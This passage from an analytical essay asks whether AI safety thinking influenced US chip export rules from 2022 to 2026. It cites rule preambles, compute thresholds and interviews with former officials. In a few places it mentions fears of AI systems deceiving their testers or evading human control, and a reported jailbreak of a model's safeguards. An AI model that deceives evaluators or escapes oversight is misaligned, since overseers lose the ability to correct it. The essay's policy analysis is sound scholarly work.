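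Private statements are a better check. Former officials have since described their concerns about AI in their own words. In its August 2022 letter to Nvidia, the government gave the same military reason that BIS put first in October. The match is imperfect evidence, because the power BIS used required it to find a risk of military use, and officials could expect Nvidia to tell its investors. Still, the letter makes it unlikely that BIS invented the military reason just to put it in the preamble.

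## Traces of AI safety thinking

The officials behind the chip controls plainly expected a great deal from AI, but that alone does not show that they shared the concerns of AI safety researchers, because a person can believe that AI will soon be enormously powerful and still have little interest in making it safe. Better evidence would be ideas, words or numbers that came from people worried about safety and that other officials would probably not have used.

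### What a defense planner would say anyway

AI safety thinking about chips includes fears that AI will be misused or that people will lose control of it, and a desire for a lead that leaves time for caution. A defense planner with no interest in AI safety would share some of these concerns.

Misuse means using a capable model to do great harm, for example by making a biological weapon. The planner would also fear misuse by a hostile army or a terrorist group, but would worry much less about a laboratory in a friendly country. Fear of misuse therefore suggests safety thinking mainly when it extends to people who are not enemies, or when officials use it to justify limits on friendly countries.

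Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop it. The clearest sign of safety thinking in a chip rule would be a warning that a general-purpose model might deceive the people testing it, because a military planner would be unlikely to give that warning. Military planners do worry about malfunctions, but in particular weapons. A 2012 Pentagon directive, for example, was meant to minimize failures in autonomous weapons that could lead to unintended attacks.

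The AI safety argument for a lead is that two developers who are level each have a reason to skip safety tests, so that the other does not release a model first. A developer who is two years ahead can spend some of that time on testing. Strategic planners also want a lead, but they want to use it as an advantage over a rival. To tell whether safety thinking influenced the controls, we therefore need to know why officials wanted a lead.

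### Why shared reasons tell us little

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that safety thinking strongly shaped a certain rule. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The reader then finds a warning in the preamble that AI could help an enemy design weapons. If safety thinking did shape the rule, the chance of finding such a warning might be 90 percent. If it did not, defense officials would probably have written much the same sentence, so the chance might be 80 percent. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

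(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) = about 33 percent

The warning has hardly changed the reader's mind, because both camps would have given it. The table shows the results of the same formula for other findings, starting from 30 percent each time.

| What the reader finds | Chance if safety thinking shaped the rule | Chance if it did not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning about enemy weapons | 90% | 80% | 33% |
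| Nothing about loss of control, and the drafters had reasons to leave it out | 85% | 98% | 27% |
| Nothing about loss of control, and the drafters could easily have included it | 30% | 98% | 12% |
| A wish to delay the spread of models until people can make them safer | 40% | 5% | 77% |

The export control law limited the purposes the drafters could cite, so their silence about AI safety is only weak evidence that it didn't influence them.

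Repetition also may add little evidence, because officials often reuse passages from earlier rules. If five rules contained the warning about enemy weapons, a reader who counted each as separate evidence would raise the estimate to 44 percent, even though the fifth copy may add nothing.

### Where the thresholds came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled computers by speed long before anyone proposed doing so for AI safety. Its older measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind that physicists use in simulations. In its October 2023 replies to comments, BIS explained that this measure describes the combined performance of many chips, while the new controls apply to single chips. The new controls also pay attention to AI training, since their measure, total processing performance (TPP), includes calculations on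 the shorter, less precise numbers that developers use to train AI models.

That attention can be traced to a small group of officials and to research on "scaling laws". Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI under President Biden, described the group's thinking in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He said the strongest technical signal had been a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others, some of whom later founded Anthropic. The paper reported that a model's errors fall predictably as developers use more computation. In its main formula for computation, the error is proportional to computation raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times as much computation leaves:

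10^(−0.05) = about 0.89 of the original error

The pattern behind the 11 percent improvement held over a very wide range, so anyone with enough chips could expect a better model. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3 model, released that May, had given him further evidence.

Some of the paper's authors cared a lot about AI safety, but the formula itself has nothing to do with safety. It is just as useful to a general who wants a better model than China's. The formula explains why officials focused on chips for AI training, but not what they feared from AI.

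Buchanan's account also makes it less likely that BIS chose the 2022 limits mainly with other uses in mind. He said he would have used the 2023 performance density measure from the start. In ChinaTalk's interview *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan said that the 2022 limit on the speed of links between chips "didn't make sense" and that officials "were learning as we went". Both men treated the limits as an imperfect way to restrict AI chips.

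The threshold for controlling model weights has a more direct link to safety research. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on the dangers that the most capable models pose to the public. It gave 10²⁶ training operations as an example of a threshold above which a regulator might presume a model could be dangerous. That October, Biden's executive order on AI used the same number as a threshold for reporting to the government, and BIS used it in the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025.

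Two of the paper's co-authors, Kevin Wolf and Tantum Collins, had links to export control and the White House. *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022) describes Wolf as a former BIS official with thirty years' experience. Collins appears to be the Teddy Collins whom Buchanan lists among the officials who worked on the first chip controls.

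Regulators may also have chosen computation as a measure for practical reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that advocates of regulating computing power argue that large training runs are easy to detect, that governments can deny people chips, and that anyone can count operations. These features would be as useful to other regulators as to safety researchers. The European Union chose a threshold ten times lower, 10²⁵ operations, for its own AI law. Still, the exact match between the paper, the executive order and the BIS rule is good evidence that an idea from safety research reached the export regulations, probably through the order.

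### "Frontier" and "dual-use foundation model"

The word "frontier" is weak evidence of AI safety thinking. Safety researchers and AI companies made "frontier AI" popular in 2023, when four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum. But economists had long written about the technological frontier, and American officials have called science a frontier since the 1940s. A commenter on the 2022 rule predicted heavy pressure on China "to stay at the frontier of AI", which is a remark about competition.

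The phrase "dual-use foundation model" combines "dual-use", which export lawyers had used for decades, with "foundation model", which Stanford researchers introduced in 2021. BIS wrote about large dual-use foundation models in its October 2023 chip rule, about two weeks before Biden signed the executive order that made the phrase well known. The two documents probably share a source inside the government, since officials must have been working on both at the same time.

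The executive order defined such a model partly by the serious risks it could pose, and gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation"

In the preamble to the AI Diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated the first two concerns in very similar words but left out the evasion of human control. Its source was the intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment. This suggests that government agencies commonly warned of misuse by then, whoever first raised the concern.

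BIS had already published the order's full definition, including the part about evading human control, in a rule it proposed in September 2024. That rule would have required American developers to report on their most powerful models, and it was based on the Defense Production Act, a law about the industries that supply the military. BIS therefore knew about the concern and was willing to print it, but four months later, writing under a different law, it named only the dangers that fit export control.

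This supports treating the absence of the fear from the chip rules as weak evidence. But it does not show that BIS officials shared the fear, since the order had required the Commerce Department to collect the reports and had supplied the definition. Officials may have copied the wording without much thought.

The phrase "know your customer" has a similar history. Banks have long had to check who their customers are, mainly to prevent money laundering. In 2023, the AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies do the same for customers who use a lot of computing power. Ansari notes that under their plan, companies would track each customer's use and give warnings as it approached a limit. In January 2026, BIS required Chinese buyers of H200 chips to have such checks. The requirement may have come partly from AI researchers, but any official worried about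 smuggling could have taken the idea directly from banking.

### "BIS agrees"

BIS's two-word reply to the October 2023 comment about AI in the wrong hands looks like its most open admission of a wider fear of AI, though the commenter, not BIS, wrote of a threat to the world. BIS did not name the commenter or say which part of the comment it agreed with.

BIS put the exchange under a heading for people who shared the security concerns it had given in 2022, and it may have been simply thanking a supporter. In replies on technical points, BIS often followed "BIS agrees" with a change to the rule, but it changed nothing here. AI in the "wrong hands" is a case of misuse, which a defense planner would also fear.

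The commenter who expected China to face pressure to stay at the AI frontier also predicted that China would explore every workable path as chips made elsewhere pulled further ahead. In the rule's next reply, BIS acknowledged the comment and repeated its earlier reasons, military-civil fusion and Xinjiang, without discussing the dangers of such a race.

### The people behind the policy

Many of the officials who developed the chip controls had written about the subject at CSET, the Georgetown research center. Jason Matheny founded it in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Buchanan worked there, as did Saif Khan and Tarun Chhabra, who both joined Biden's National Security Council. Matheny worked in the White House in 2021 and part of 2022. A few months before the first rule came out, he left to run RAND, a research organization with close ties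 to the US government.

CSET's papers made the case for chip controls early. In a February 2020 paper, Carrick Flynn, who had worked at an Oxford institute that studied threats to humanity's survival, argued that controls on general AI software would fail and that chipmaking equipment was a better target. Two months later, Khan and Alexander Mann pointed out that the United States and a few allied democracies dominated the supply chain for AI chips, which created an opportunity for export controls.

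These papers are strong evidence of where the policy's technical ideas came from, but weaker evidence of a safety motive, because their arguments were mostly about national security and competition with China. A researcher funded by a safety-minded foundation may have had safety in mind while writing for officials who did not, but the same papers would have made sense to someone who cared only about China.

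AI safety thinking could also reach policymakers through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission recommended staying at least two generations ahead in advanced chips and working with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment. Matheny was a member, but the commission also included technology executives and former defense officials, and it justified the lead mainly by military and economic competition. In 2022, Sullivan went further and rejected a lead of a couple of generations as too small.

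In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra gave an even older precedent for a large lead. He said that Western governments did not try to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind during the Cold War. By his account, that idea became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States no longer had a major rival planning to fight it. On this view, Sullivan was returning to an old policy that did not depend on any theory about AI.

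### What former officials say now

Chhabra, who now runs national security policy at Anthropic, said in that September 2025 interview that the development of language models had been "a big focus" of the 2022 rule, but that "the easiest thing for people to understand" was the chips' use in computers for nuclear modeling and weapons design. He added that this use was real, "but not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls."

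If he is right, the weapons argument was true but was not the main reason for the rule. His account deserves some weight because it is awkward for the government he served, and because the chip limits fit AI training much better than nuclear simulation. But he was speaking three years later, when language models were famous and he had joined a company that makes them, so he may remember having had more foresight than he did.

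Buchanan remembers the balance differently. He told ChinaTalk that officials had cited nuclear weapons and "cryptologic modeling" (work on codes), and that "everything in that justification is completely true." In his view, the controls made sense even without artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He also said the scaling laws had convinced him and his colleagues that computing power was important. He disclosed in the interview that he advises Anthropic and other AI companies.

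The two accounts fit together reasonably well. A small group believed that large models would become very important, and it chose reasons that other departments would accept without sharing that belief. Buchanan thinks the published reasons would have been enough on their own, but Chhabra's remark about scale suggests that the nuclear argument, at least, could not have justified such broad controls.

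Neither man said that he had supported the 2022 rule because he feared losing control of AI. Buchanan wanted a lead in computing power for defense reasons. He said the best case for the lead is that "it buys us time", which sounds like the safety argument about races, but he added that the United States had to use this time to bring AI into its military and intelligence work. He compared the danger of wasting it to the fate of Britain and France, which invented the tank but left Germany to work out how to use it.

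In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a 2025 conversation with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, Buchanan said the Biden team had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office. He said the next team would have to deal with it as a matter of national security and economic strength. This is good evidence that the Biden team expected much more powerful AI, and its stated purposes were again security and prosperity.

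Sullivan was their superior, and his account focuses least on AI itself. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a 2025 podcast interview, he said the "original impetus" was to avoid giving a competitor something it could use to gain a national security advantage. He said large language models later made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard", meaning which technologies to protect. Chhabra dates the focus on language models earlier, to 2022. Both accounts could be accurate, because a staff member and the official who approves the policy may have different reasons for the same rule.

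Sullivan told the podcast that he takes existential risks from AI seriously but finds them "too imponderable at the moment" to guide policy. He preferred to work on concrete problems, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups. Demonstrations of language models early in his time in office had made an impression on him. Biden's White House did address some of these dangers through diplomacy, by opening talks with China on AI risks.

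Buchanan also told ChinaTalk that the controls were limited by the risk of Chinese retaliation, the views of allies and American companies, and the wish to leave ordinary commercial uses alone. These are the usual constraints on export policy. He said he had wanted to be more aggressive than the final policy, so even if safety concerns influenced some of the staff, other considerations determined how far the rules went.

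### Advice from safety groups and RAND

BIS took comments only after issuing the main rules, so safety groups could have used comments to influence only later revisions. Any such influence is hard to detect, because BIS usually summarizes comments without naming the writers, and safety groups often make national security arguments themselves.

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, supported the AI Diffusion rule in a submission in April 2025. It asked BIS to reduce the number of chips that buyers in second-tier countries could get without a license, and it called for more enforcement funding. It argued mainly that the United States had to keep its computing advantage over China and stop smuggling. If BIS had accepted these requests and repeated the company's reasons, a reader would have found only a concern about China.

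RAND had a more direct route into government. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting Biden's executive order on AI, from which BIS took its training threshold. According to other reports, RAND also had a part in the AI Diffusion rule. No published draft shows which passages, if any, came from RAND.

The rule's security requirements resemble RAND's advice. In a May 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND researchers recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and strengthening the interfaces through which people use a model. BIS included similar measures for the most advanced models. The rule's drafters probably knew the report, which was the most detailed public study of the subject. But protecting valuable software from Chinese spies is also a normal security goal, so the resemblance is stronger evidence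 of RAND's technical influence than of a concern about AI safety.

### Did safety advocates drive the controls?

The timing of the first rule is one reason to think AI safety concerns influenced the controls. The officials who designed it started work in 2021, when few people in Washington cared about large AI models. They had read the scaling research, some had worked at a center financed by a major AI safety funder, and they set the chip limits around the A100. Chhabra has since said that language models were a large part of the reason. By January 2025, BIS was writing about the risk of terrorists using stolen models and the need for time to make advanced AI safer.

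Part of this case depends on assuming that people who believed AI would be powerful also believed in AI safety. The two beliefs often went together, because safety researchers were among the first to take large models seriously. But the belief in powerful AI is enough to explain the 2022 rule. Anyone who thought large models would decide future wars would have wanted to keep A100s from China, whether or not they worried about the models themselves.

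Safety-minded AI executives and China hawks sometimes argued side by side. In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework*, a podcast from the day the AI Diffusion rule was released, Gregory Allen attributed the policy to a belief that AI could surpass Nobel Prize winners by 2027, and that "it matters a lot that we get there before China." His description closely follows a Wall Street Journal article that Amodei had written a week earlier with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term who was known for his tough views on China. Because the two men wrote the article together, it is not possible to tell from its arguments which of their concerns led to the policy.

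The case against an AI safety influence begins before Biden took office. The first Trump administration restricted the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE and pressed the Netherlands to block exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Sullivan says in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* that the Trump team "started" the technology restrictions and Biden's team built them into a full strategy. Politicians who were tough on China also had plenty of power of their own. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both parties in Congress cheered the chip controls, and Republicans wanted more.

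This history explains why the United States would have restricted some Chinese technology even if no one had worked on AI safety, but it explains the form of the October 2022 rule less well. Earlier restrictions on China mostly targeted companies or factory machines, while the new rule covered the fastest data center chips for every buyer in China. That choice required someone in the White House who thought, as Buchanan's group did, that computing power would determine the future of AI.

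Most likely, rivalry with China provided the political support for the controls, and people influenced by research on large AI models decided which chips to control. Some of those people probably had safety concerns too. Without those people, the United States would still have restricted Chinese chipmaking, but it might have waited until after ChatGPT's release to restrict AI chips so broadly.

### The evidence rule by rule

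The grades below cover the text and terms of each rule. "Weak" means a defense planner would probably have written the same thing. "Moderate" means safety thinking is a better explanation but another is plausible. "Strong" means the text is hard to explain without safety thinking.

| Rule | Misuse by anyone | Loss of control | Time for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | None | None | None |
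| October 2023 (chips) | Weak | None | None |
| December 2024 | Moderate | None | None |
| January 2025 (AI Diffusion) | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| January 2026 | None | None | None |
| November 2026 | Weak | None | None |

The text of the October 2022 rule gives no reason to suspect a safety motive. The former officials' accounts are good evidence that expectations about large models helped shape that rule, but they contain little about safety. The October 2023 rule contains more about AI models and includes the "BIS agrees" reply, but its stated fears still center on the Chinese military.

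The December 2024 controls get a higher grade because they mention weapons development by non-experts, but the grade is only "moderate" because the intelligence agencies had adopted the same concern by then.

The AI Diffusion rule contains by far the strongest evidence of AI safety thinking. In it, BIS wrote that performance might keep improving as developers increased "the scale and efficiency of their models", which is close to the scaling argument that had convinced Buchanan. The evidence that BIS worried about misuse is graded "strong" because the agency feared terrorists and set limits on friendly countries. The evidence that it wanted to gain time is only "moderate", because the same delay would have protected the American lead. The evidence for concern about loss of control is "weak", because it consists of a single sentence borrowed from another source.

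The Bureau of Industry and Security used the word "safety" once in the preamble to the January 2026 rule, in a general description of what testing laboratories do. Under the rule, the laboratories were to check the chips' speed. An official who feared advanced AI no matter who had it would also have found the rule hard to support, because it made faster chips available to Chinese developers.

The November 2026 rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent, a restriction some safety advocates had wanted. Morrison Foerster describes it as part of a longer effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to build and use frontier models for "military and civilian purposes". The rivalry between the US and China could explain that effort, and the scandal at Nvidia gave the administration another reason to act. BIS has also removed the control on model weights, the part of the export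 regulations most closely tied to safety research.

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models is harder to assess because the government has not published it. Chris McGuire, whom Buchanan lists among the officials behind the 2022 controls, told ChinaTalk that the order was a private letter to the company and that some details were still not public. The reported dispute over a jailbreak suggests that officials feared misuse by anyone who could get past the model's safeguards. If so, the order is their most direct action on that concern.
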